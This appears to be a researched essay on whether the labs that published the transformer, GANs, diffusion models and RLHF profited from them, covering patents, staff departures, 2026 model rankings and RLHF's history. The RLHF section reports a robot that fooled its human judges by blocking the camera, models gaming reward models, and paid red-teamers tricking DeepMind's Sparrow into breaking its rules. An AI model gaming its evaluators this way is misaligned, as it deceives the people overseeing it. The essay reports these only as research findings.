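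User numbers changed much more smoothly than the rankings. The two companies count users over different periods, so it is safest to compare their growth rates. The Gemini app's monthly users nearly tripled between March 2025 and October 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew at most 2.4-fold over almost the same period. Gemini was catching up but probably still had fewer users.

The Gemini app reached 950 million monthly users in July 2026, though Google had no model in the top ten that month. Most people apparently don't choose a chatbot by its test scores, and Google can put Gemini in front of them through Android phones, its browser and its search page. Publishing the transformer did not reduce that large advantage. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without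 the best one.

### What became of the eight authors

In a talk at Stanford, Sergey Brin credited the transformer to Noam Shazeer, but "Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors in random order and describes their contributions as equal. According to the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working versions, and Shazeer devised the scaled attention formula and the idea of running several attention calculations in parallel.

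All eight of the transformer paper's authors had left Google or announced their departure by July 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Essential AI, Uszkoreit started a biotechnology company, and Polosukhin started a blockchain company. In 2021, Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI and Shazeer left for Character.AI. A Bloomberg columnist put the combined value of the authors' businesses at about $4.1 billion in 2023, which is small compared with Google's earnings.

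Most of the transformer's inventors left after Google had been slow, so their leaving can hardly have caused the slowness. Several people the columnist interviewed said that ideas at Google had to pass through layers of managers. Polosukhin said that Google wouldn't move unless an idea was "a billion-dollar business". A start-up must have looked attractive to people who had just invented something and wanted to see it used.

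Shazeer's second departure is a better test of how much one researcher matters. Google had made him a co-leader of Gemini after his expensive return. Axios reported that two days after he announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced that he was going to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left.

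Google released Argon three and a half months later and had the top model on the index a month after that. Shazeer probably influenced Gemini 4 before he left, so his absence may hurt later models more than this one. Still, losing a transformer author for the second time didn't keep Google from the frontier for long. Nolan's interviews suggest the bad year partly caused the departures. Staff mentioned exhaustion, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in laboratories about to go public.

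### The patent Google has not used

Google both patented and published the transformer. The Canadian patent record, *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023), gives 23 May 2017 as the date of the first application, about three weeks before the paper came out. Google owns the patent, and the record lists all eight authors as inventors.

Google received its first American patent on the transformer on 22 October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*. It received another in July 2020, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), and filed a further application in the same patent family, under the same title, in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024).

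The Canadian claims extend beyond the original design with both an encoder and a decoder, although some people argue that these patents cover only that design and so don't apply to GPT models. The claims include a method of generating text one piece at a time by applying self-attention to the pieces already written, without an encoder, which is roughly how a GPT model works. Google separately applied for a patent on the version without an encoder, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). It received the American patent in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*.

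Google doesn't seem to have sued anyone over the transformer. Stanford Law School's *Google LLC*, part of a database of American patent cases, lists only one suit in which Google LLC asserted its own patents, against the speaker maker Sonos in 2022, and 81 in which others accused Google of infringement. The database wouldn't show private licences or threats, so it can't rule out that Google used the patents as leverage, but a lawsuit against OpenAI would have been hard to miss.

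Google may have had several reasons for not suing. OpenAI's main backer was Microsoft, which holds many patents and could have countersued. American courts often reject software patents as abstract ideas, so Google might have lost the patent along with the case. Google also faces many patent suits itself and may not want to encourage more. It doesn't appear to have explained its thinking publicly, and no court has tested how strong the patents are.

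AT&T's patents on convolutional networks expired before the technique made much money. Google's timing was far better, because its Canadian patent on the transformer can run until May 2038, twenty years from filing. By publishing, Google gave away the knowledge of how to build a transformer, but it kept a legal claim. Rivals used the idea freely partly because Google has so far chosen not to enforce that claim.

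### What secrecy would have changed

Keeping the paper secret would have helped Google only until somebody else found the same design, and others were already close. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added a form of attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and several groups had tried self-attention since. In May 2017 a team at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolution so that chips could work in parallel, which was also a goal of the transformer. Chen, Firat and colleagues recounted in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) that, within a year, the convolutional design overtook recurrent networks and the transformer then overtook it.

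The last step, removing recurrence, was not obvious, however. Jones said it "sounded mad" at the time, and Uszkoreit met with disbelief when he drew the new design on Google's whiteboards. A rival might have needed a year or two to try it, though this is a guess. Five years seems too long, because so many capable people were working on the problem.

The secret would also have been hard to keep. Polosukhin was already preparing to leave when the project began, and Gomez had come from the University of Toronto. Kaiser would have taken the idea to OpenAI by 2021 at the latest. Secrecy would have made the departures more harmful, unlike the other things people blame for Google's lost lead, because each person who left would have taken knowledge that rivals couldn't get from a paper.

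If the transformer had stayed secret for two years and everything at OpenAI had happened two years later, ChatGPT would have appeared in late 2024. Google announced LaMDA in 2021, so it would have had more than three years to release a chatbot first. It probably still wouldn't have. Brin blamed Google's failure to do so on too little investment in computing and a fear of chatbots' mistakes, and keeping the paper secret would have changed neither. Google wasn't short of people. By one estimate it had 7,133 working on AI in early 2023, when OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers.

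Google's fear of errors was reasonable up to a point, since chatbots did make things up and a search company depends on users' trust. But this motive is hard to separate from the wish to protect search revenue. A technology analyst told O'Brien that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Google depended on the advertising beside its results, while OpenAI had no such business to protect. Brin didn't mention advertising at Stanford, but Nolan's sources described Google as preoccupied with its search traffic again in 2025, which makes it more likely that the same concern influenced Google before 2022.

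Keeping the transformer secret could have helped Google even if it had done nothing with the extra time. It would have had two more years without a serious rival in answering people's questions, and incumbents generally profit from delay. But the benefit is hard to find in Google's accounts, because its search revenue kept growing after ChatGPT arrived. Secrecy would also have deprived Google of whatever it gained from the thousands of outside researchers who tested and improved the transformer.

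Google's slump in 2026 is a rough test of whether publishing caused it to lose its lead. DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules in 2025, and Google had released no new paper comparable to the 2017 transformer paper. It fell behind anyway, and the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed its neglect of coding.

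## Who gained from the two main methods of generating images?

University researchers did most of the work of inventing the two main methods of generating images, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. Unlike Google, which could use the transformer in its products, they had no products in which to use their inventions. Nvidia took the lead in GANs within about three years of their invention. Diffusion models then made that lead much less valuable, and different companies profited from diffusion models. By late 2026 OpenAI's image models ranked first, and they may no longer rely mainly on diffusion.

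### How a GAN works

A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and gives the probability that it is real rather than generated. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side has to improve because the other does, until the police can no longer tell forged notes from real ones.

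The formula for this game is

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In this formula, x is a real picture, z is the random input, and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z. D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real, and E is the average over many pictures. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which makes this a minimax game.

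If the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2, V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. This is fairly close to its maximum of 0, so the discriminator is telling them apart well. Backpropagation through the discriminator and into the generator calculates how to change the generator's weights to make the fake more convincing. If the fakes improve until they score 0.6, V falls to ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 = −1.02.

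The best possible discriminator compares how common a picture is among real pictures and among generated ones. If it is three times as common among the real ones, the discriminator should output 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Once the generator produces every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs in reality, the best output is always 0.5, and V is 2 × ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V the generator can reach against a perfect discriminator, and that it can do so only by matching the real distribution exactly.

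### Why GANs were hard to train

Training was guaranteed to reach this point only if it could adjust the generator's distribution directly. In practice it can adjust only a network's weights, and Ian Goodfellow acknowledged in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the theoretical results "do not apply" in that case.

GANs can go round in circles, and a much simpler game shows a similar problem. One player chooses x to make x × y small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The game is in balance when both are 0. If they start at x = 1 and y = 1 and each takes a step of 0.1 times the slope, x becomes 0.9 and y becomes 1.1. Both moves are sensible, but the squared distance from the balance point rises from 2 to 2.02. It grows by 1 per cent with every step, so the players spiral outwards for ever.

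Another problem comes early in training, when the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, a small rise in its raw score (before conversion to a probability) changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times that rise. The generator therefore gets almost no signal when it has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise log D instead, which changes by 0.99 times the rise, so the signal is about a hundred times as strong.

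The generator can also find a few pictures that fool the discriminator and keep producing them regardless of the random input, which most researchers now call mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Balancing the two networks' training took patience and luck, and the 2017 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* called GANs "notoriously hard to train".

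Researchers put up with this because a GAN could produce a sharp picture in a single pass through the network. The first results, images of handwritten digits, small faces and tiny photographs, were modest. Goodfellow and colleagues said only that they were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing models. By their own rough statistical measure, the GAN ranked first of four methods on digits and second on faces.

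### The argument over who invented GANs

*Generative Adversarial Nets* had eight authors, all of whom gave the University of Montreal as their address. Goodfellow, then a doctoral student, has often said that the idea came to him during an argument in a bar. He went home, wrote the program that night, and it worked the first time. The team put its code online with the paper.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had trained networks on graphics chips before AlexNet, thinks the idea behind GANs was his. In 1990 he described two networks, one that chose actions and one that predicted their results. The predictor learned to reduce its errors, and the other network was rewarded for causing them, so it favoured actions whose results were hard to predict. He called this artificial curiosity. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019) he argued that a GAN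 is the same arrangement, in which the action is to produce a picture and the result is whether it counts as real. He also pointed to his 1991 method of predictability minimisation, in which one network learns features of the data such that a second network cannot predict any feature from the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned neither idea when they discussed related work in the first version of the GAN paper, from June 2014. In the version published that December, they replied about predictability minimisation. They wrote that the contest between the networks was the whole of a GAN's training, whereas Schmidhuber had used it as an addition to some other task. They also noted that a GAN's generator passes an entire picture to the opposing network, while the older method compares single numbers. Schmidhuber was not satisfied, and he interrupted Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial to press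 the point.

The Montreal team counts as the originator here because the people who built image generators learned the method from its 2014 paper, much as Rumelhart and his co-authors count as the originators of backpropagation. Schmidhuber's 1990 networks also had directly opposed goals, and the Montreal team should probably have cited them. If Schmidhuber is right that the two ideas are the same, the method had been in print for 24 years without anyone making much use of it, which suggests that publishing an idea does not necessarily help rivals quickly.

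### Nvidia's lead and what it earned

The most striking GANs came from a group of Nvidia researchers in Finland led by Tero Karras. Their Progressive GAN of October 2017 began with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels and added layers to both networks until the pictures reached 1,024 × 1,024. This way, the networks learned the general layout of a face before details such as eyelashes. Training took four days on eight Nvidia chips.

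StyleGAN followed in December 2018. It fed the random input into every layer of the generator, so users could change broad features such as the pose of a head separately from fine ones such as hair colour. Nvidia released the code two months later, for non-commercial use only. Phillip Wang, a software engineer, used it for the website This Person Does Not Exist, which showed a new invented face whenever someone reloaded the page. But Nvidia led mainly in faces. DeepMind's BigGAN, also from 2018, was better at generating varied images like the photographs in ImageNet.

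GANs were used in a few products. In October 2020, Adobe added a filter to Photoshop that used Nvidia's technology to change a person's expression or apparent age. Nvidia offered Canvas, a free program that turned rough sketches into landscapes, and small companies sold invented faces for advertisements. It is hard to find much revenue from these products. Adobe included its filter in a subscription that people already paid for, and Nvidia's accounts don't list revenue from its StyleGAN model separately. One of the few clear prices is the $432,500 paid at a Christie's auction in October 2018 for *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait made with a GAN. The Paris collective that made it used code that Robbie Barrat, a young programmer, had put online for free.

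Nvidia could give its work away because nearly every laboratory that trained a GAN used Nvidia chips. StyleGAN was good advertising for those chips.

Goodfellow did well too, though mainly as an employee. He went to Google after his doctorate, moved to OpenAI in 2016, returned to Google a year later and became a director of machine learning at Apple in 2019. He resigned in 2022 over Apple's return-to-office policy and joined DeepMind. OpenAI's tax return shows that it paid him more than $800,000 for part of 2016, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. None of these companies overtook Nvidia in GANs by hiring him.

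### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the computer takes a real picture and mixes in random noise, like the static on an old television. A common version has 1,000 levels of noise, the last of which leaves almost nothing of the picture. At level t the noisy picture is

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, a random number for each pixel. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows. The network receives the noisy picture and the level t, and it has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average squared error,

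L = E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²]

where ε̂ is the network's prediction.

If a pixel's value is 0.8, aₜ is 0.25 and the noise is −1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 1 = −0.466. If the network predicts noise of −0.8, the squared error is 0.04. Solving the formula for the original pixel with this prediction gives 0.45 instead of 0.8. The error in the pixel is larger than the error in the noise because most of the network's input is noise.

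For this reason the model recovers a picture gradually. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of what it predicts to be noise and adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise. Early steps settle the rough composition, and later steps fill in the detail. To make the picture match a request, developers also give the network a numerical version of a caption, both during training and when generating images.

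Training a diffusion model is far more stable than training a GAN. The computer added the noise itself, so the right answer is known exactly, and there is no competing network to keep in balance. But generating images is slower, because early diffusion models needed 1,000 passes through the network for each picture, while a GAN needs one.

### Four universities and OpenAI

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, at Stanford and Berkeley, introduced diffusion models in 2015. They took the idea from physics, where diffusion gradually destroys structure, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. The pictures were not as good as those from GANs, and few people adopted the method.

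In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, developed nearly the same method from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. That change is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, apart from scaling. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley connected the two approaches in June 2020 and introduced the simple squared error above. The full theory gives each noise level its own weight in the loss. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which shifted the emphasis of training to the harder, noisier levels and improved the pictures.

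Researchers usually measure such progress by Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network extracts features from thousands of real and generated pictures, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are, so a lower score is better. On a standard set of tiny photographs, Song and Ermon's method had scored 25.32, while Ho and colleagues' method scored 3.17, better than most GANs.

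In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They improved the design of the diffusion model's network and added a second network that recognised categories. At each step, the second network adjusted the picture to better match the requested category, which improved quality but reduced variety somewhat. Dhariwal and Nichol compared their results on ImageNet with those of BigGAN-deep, a later version of DeepMind's model.

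| Picture size in pixels | OpenAI's diffusion model (FID) | BigGAN-deep (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 2.97 | 6.02 |
| 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 |
| 512 × 512 | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Adding another diffusion model to enlarge smaller pictures improved the score at the largest size to 3.85. But Dhariwal and Nichol were comparing their own method with a GAN more than two years old, and GANs went on improving on this test. In early 2022 a group in Tübingen scored 2.30 at the middle size with an enlarged StyleGAN. Diffusion models, however, were much easier to train on huge, varied collections of captioned pictures, and this probably mattered more than a difference of a point or two in FID.

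The remaining obstacle was the amount of computation required. In December 2021 Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues, most of them at the University of Munich and one at the video start-up Runway, published latent diffusion, which compresses the picture and then adds and removes noise in the compressed version. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the version later used in Stable Diffusion reduced these to 16,384, or one forty-eighth as many. A separate network turns the result back into a full picture. The Munich group trained the compressing network partly with a discriminator, a component of GANs, the method that diffusion replaced.

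### Four launches in 2022

Within five months of one another, four organisations showed or released systems that could draw almost anything from a written description.

| System | First shown | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 |
| Imagen (Google) | 23 May 2022 | Not in 2022 |
| Midjourney | Limited test in early 2022 | 12 July 2022 |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | August 2022 | 22 August 2022 |

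OpenAI's DALL-E 2 impressed the public first, but OpenAI kept a waiting list for almost six months, partly because it feared misuse. Two much smaller companies opened their image generators to the public before it did. By the time OpenAI dropped the list, DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users making two million images a day.

Google may have had the best model. On a standard set of captions, it reported an FID, where lower is better, of 7.27 for Imagen and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. It declined to release Imagen, citing stereotypes in the training data and the risk of misuse, and was similarly cautious with its chatbots. By then Google employed two of the originators, Ho and Sohl-Dickstein, but that didn't make it a leader in deployment. Ho and several other members of the Imagen team soon left to found a competitor, Ideogram.

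Midjourney gained commercially from image generation, though it had invented neither method and published almost nothing about its own model. David Holz founded the company without outside investors and offered its image generator through the chat service Discord. He said in August 2022 that it was already profitable, and press reports put its 2023 revenue at around $200 million, with a few dozen employees. People paid for subscriptions because they liked how its pictures looked.

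Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power that the Munich researchers lacked. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that training Stable Diffusion had taken about 150,000 chip-hours and cost $600,000, a sum far easier for a technology company to afford than for most university departments. The training pictures came from a collection assembled by LAION, a German non-profit, and OpenAI had made public the network that interpreted captions. Stability AI let anyone download the finished model, which could run on a good gaming computer, and two months later it raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.

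Stability AI then struggled to charge for a model that people could use for free. It also lacked full control over the model. In October 2022, Runway released version 1.5 before Stability AI was ready to, and Stability AI asked the hosting site to take it down, then withdrew the request. The Information reported that Stability AI had revenue of less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024. Mostaque resigned that March. Rombach and some of his co-authors on the latent-diffusion paper, who had joined the company, left at about the same time.

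### The inventors' own company

Rombach and three of his four co-authors on latent diffusion then formed Black Forest Labs, which launched in August 2024 with the model FLUX.1 and $31 million from investors. A funding round announced in December 2025 valued the company at $3.25 billion. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that the company had raised more than $450 million by October 2026, and names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the companies building on its models. Those models had generated more than 51 million pictures for users of Envato, a design platform, roughly a quarter of the pictures generated there.

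The company is still small. When Rombach spoke to leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, he called it a "90-person frontier AI lab", according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). It sells access to its best models and gives smaller ones away. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes one of these smaller models, which has open weights and 5.6 billion parameters. It ranked above larger open models in the company's own tests.

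Black Forest Labs has slipped on quality. In December 2025 it held fourth and fifth place in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), the image ranking of the voting site now called Arena. In September 2026 its best entry, the older model FLUX.2, was 22nd in a similar ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The company has since released two newer generations. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, Black Forest Labs advertises the newest as the world's fastest frontier image model, at about three seconds a picture. It also cites outside rankings that put the model 14 places above its predecessor and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1.

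By then, a model could beat Google's and still not rank first. The new FLUX competes more on price. It costs 3 cents a picture in its better mode, while Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's best model, at its highest setting, at 21 cents.

This is still a remarkable success by the standards of university inventors. Black Forest Labs was founded more than two years after the latent-diffusion paper, when everyone in the field could read the method and download the model. Since the published model was free, investors seem to have paid for the founders' skill in building the next one.

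### Who leads in late 2026

OpenAI has held first place only since the spring. The rankings use Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. A model rated 100 points higher should be preferred about 64 per cent of the time.

In December 2025 OpenAI was 29 points ahead of Google on Arena, a lead that should win slightly more than half of votes between the two. Google took first place with Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026 (*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*). According to Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 retook first place in April by more than 240 points, the largest gap in the ranking's history. A model that far ahead should win about four in five votes.

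Rivals have since closed much of the gap. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that Microsoft had passed Google, Meta and xAI in August. By 29 November, OpenAI held the top three places in Arena's (2026) art category. Microsoft was fourth, 46 points behind the leader, and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was 13th. The art category covers only some of the requests people make, so the overall gaps may differ. IT之家 reported that the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, entered the main ranking at 11th in the same week, while it was ninth in the art category.

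OpenAI also generates a very large number of pictures. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than three billion a week in September. That total includes pictures made through other companies' software, and Google may count differently, so it doesn't establish OpenAI's market share. ChatGPT's popularity surely helps, because its users can ask for a picture without choosing an image generator.

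The systems that started the boom ranked low among the 165 models that Artificial Analysis compared in September 2026. Stability AI's best model was 130th, DALL-E 2 was 163rd and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was last. Midjourney's highest entry was 112th, but it was a test version from April 2025, and Midjourney's customers may care more about a distinctive look than about winning votes against other models.

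### Do the leaders still use diffusion?

OpenAI changed its method in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL-E as a diffusion model and the new generator as autoregressive, and calls the new approach significantly more capable than DALL-E 3. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a GPT model writes text. The new generator can therefore draw on what the language model has learned, and it became much better at putting legible words into pictures.

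GPT-4o may still use diffusion for part of its image generation. The best guess in the newsletter Interconnects was that GPT-4o first makes a rough picture in patches, from top left to bottom right, and then uses a diffusion model to finish it. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) tested this idea by training a classifier to distinguish pictures finished by diffusion from those finished autoregressively. The classifier put GPT-4o's pictures in the diffusion group. This is decent evidence about the 2025 model, but the classifier could have relied on some other trait, and OpenAI has released several image models since.

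Google reveals even less about Nano Banana 2, which combines a transformer based on Gemini 3 Flash with a rendering model that Google hasn't described. Black Forest Labs built FLUX.1 on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into a picture gradually. So diffusion is still widely used, but at the top of the rankings it seems to have become one component of a system built around a large language model.

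The autoregressive approach wasn't new either. OpenAI's first DALL-E, in January 2021, had used a transformer in this way, and according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, Google had shown a similar system, Parti, in 2022. OpenAI switched methods and then switched back in about four years. It could do this because none of its main assets (its computers, researchers and later its users) was tied to either method.

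### What universities and Nvidia could have kept

The universities had no business that a new image generator could harm, so they had little reason to hold anything back. Google did have a reason, and it left Imagen unreleased while a start-up gave away a model based on the Munich group's work. But a university that kept its method secret would have had no way to use it. Montreal couldn't have trained in 2014 the GANs that Nvidia later made, and Munich needed someone else's chips even to turn its own invention into Stable Diffusion. The universities lost very little by publishing, and their researchers gained the reputation on which Goodfellow's jobs and Rombach's company depended.

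Nvidia had more to lose, and it lost its lead because diffusion overtook its method, not because it had published. About three and a half years passed between Progressive GAN and OpenAI's comparison of the two methods. If Nvidia had kept StyleGAN secret, other companies might have generated worse faces for a while, but researchers at Stanford and Berkeley would still have developed diffusion, because they didn't need StyleGAN to do it. Karras and his colleagues had to start again with the new method, but they did so quickly and in 2022 published an influential study of how to design diffusion models. Nvidia's chip customers hardly had to change anything, since both methods ran on the same hardware.

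## Did the labs that developed training from human feedback lead in using it?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and published it in June 2017. Unlike the universities that invented image generators, both laboratories were well funded and could have used their technique in products. OpenAI was the first to do so and later used RLHF to make ChatGPT. DeepMind built a chatbot with RLHF but never released the chatbot. Two of the researchers on the 2017 paper helped to found Anthropic, which released its own chatbot a few months after ChatGPT.

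### How RLHF works

Learning to predict the next word doesn't make a language model good at following instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many of the web pages it learned from contain lists of questions. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences to score the model's answers, then trains the model to give answers that score higher.

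The first step is to show people pairs of outputs and record which one they choose. The second is to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each output a number, so that its numbers agree with people's choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and exp(a) is e raised to the power a. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, because 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73. Its error is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Backpropagation then raises the chosen output's score and lowers the other's, with an adjustment 2.7 times as large if the person picks B. The prediction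 depends only on the difference between the scores. The Elo ratings of image generators use the same formula with a different scale.

In the third step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only imitates people's judgement, and a language model can learn to write answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

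score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models would write that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If r is 3, β is 0.5 and the new model is four times as likely as the original to write the answer, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.69 and the score is about 2.31.

### From TAMER to a backflip

Researchers were training programs from human judgement before 2017. In the late 2000s, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin developed TAMER, in which a person watched a program act and rated its behaviour, and the program learned to predict the ratings. By 2012, a group led by Riad Akrour was instead asking people to compare whole attempts at a task.

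Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. They made it practical for deep neural networks, which may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch. People compared clips of one or two seconds, covering less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and the reward model judged the rest. DeepMind (2017) credited the paper to Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI.

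In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The training used about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. The experiment was more a demonstration than a test, since the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye.

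The more careful tests used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the program. With 700 human comparisons, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, its results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed, and it never got past the first level of one of them, Qbert.

Two failures showed that the method depends on good, recent feedback. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. A laboratory using RLHF therefore needs a continuing supply of attentive human judges, which it cannot get from a published paper.

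### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Over the next few years, OpenAI moved the method from robots to text, starting with tasks such as summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, and called the result InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors answered about 13,000 prompts to give GPT-3 good examples to imitate. For a further 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine outputs gives 36 pairs to compare. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs, then trained the language model to score well on it, using 31,000 prompts. For the largest version, this last stage took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

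The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's.

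These contractors judged the small model better than GPT-3 at giving people what they had asked for, though it probably didn't know more. They agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. But a separate group that had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did, so the model had learned more than the preferences of its trainers.

OpenAI also benefited from already having customers. Most of the prompts came from people trying out its models on a test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their data for training. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN, a Google collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 78 per cent of the time. Classification and question answering, which tend to be common in academic collections,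 made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Using prompts from OpenAI's own customers favoured InstructGPT in the comparison, but those customers were also the people OpenAI was trying to serve.

InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's paying customers in January 2022, after more than a year of trials. OpenAI described this as the first time its product had used its alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend. Ten months later, OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods. The main change was that trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

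ChatGPT's underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training in early 2022, so OpenAI could probably have released something similar months earlier. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* relays his account that OpenAI hurried the launch after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If this second-hand account is true, fear of a competitor prompted the launch, not a technical advance.

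### Sparrow

DeepMind presented its own chatbot, Sparrow, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters and, much as OpenAI had, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of its responses. They also wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Paid participants each received one rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it. The researchers trained a second reward model on these conversations to predict violations, and used both reward models to train Sparrow.

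Participants got Sparrow to break the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations. Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage it based an answer on, and for factual questions this evidence supported the answer 78 per cent of the time. ChatGPT couldn't cite sources at launch, so Sparrow was ahead in at least one respect.

Even so, DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, one of its lead researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that it had too many biases and other flaws to deploy. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI, where he co-authored its 2019 work on applying RLHF to text, so DeepMind had tacit knowledge of the technique as well as the published paper.

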